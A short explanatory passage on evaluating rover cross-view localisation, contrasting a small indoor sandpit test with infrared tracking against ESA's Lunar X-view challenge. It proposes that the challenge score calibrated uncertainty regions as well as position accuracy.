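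Indoor tests have better reference positions but cover less ground. *Vision Foundation Models for Domain Generalisable Cross-View Localisation* (2026) tested a small rover in a 3 m by 5 m sandpit in Adelaide, using infrared cameras to track its position and orientation. This tracking could reveal errors far smaller than 0.5 m, the accuracy of the specialists' positions on Mars. But a sandpit has little variety in terrain, and the lamps were fixed, so the test would not reveal errors that depend on the landscape or on moving shadows.

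ESA's Lunar X-view challenge opened on 1 November 2026. Participants' algorithms have to find a rover's location from a ground-level panorama and an orbital map. ESA (2026) says its website will score all entries automatically. The announcement does not mention uncertainty estimates, so the challenge appears to measure only accuracy.

If ESA scores only the position, participants gain nothing by reporting that a panorama fits two places equally well. ESA could test calibration with the same images by also asking for a region with a 95% chance of containing the rover, then scoring how often these regions contain the true position and how large they are.
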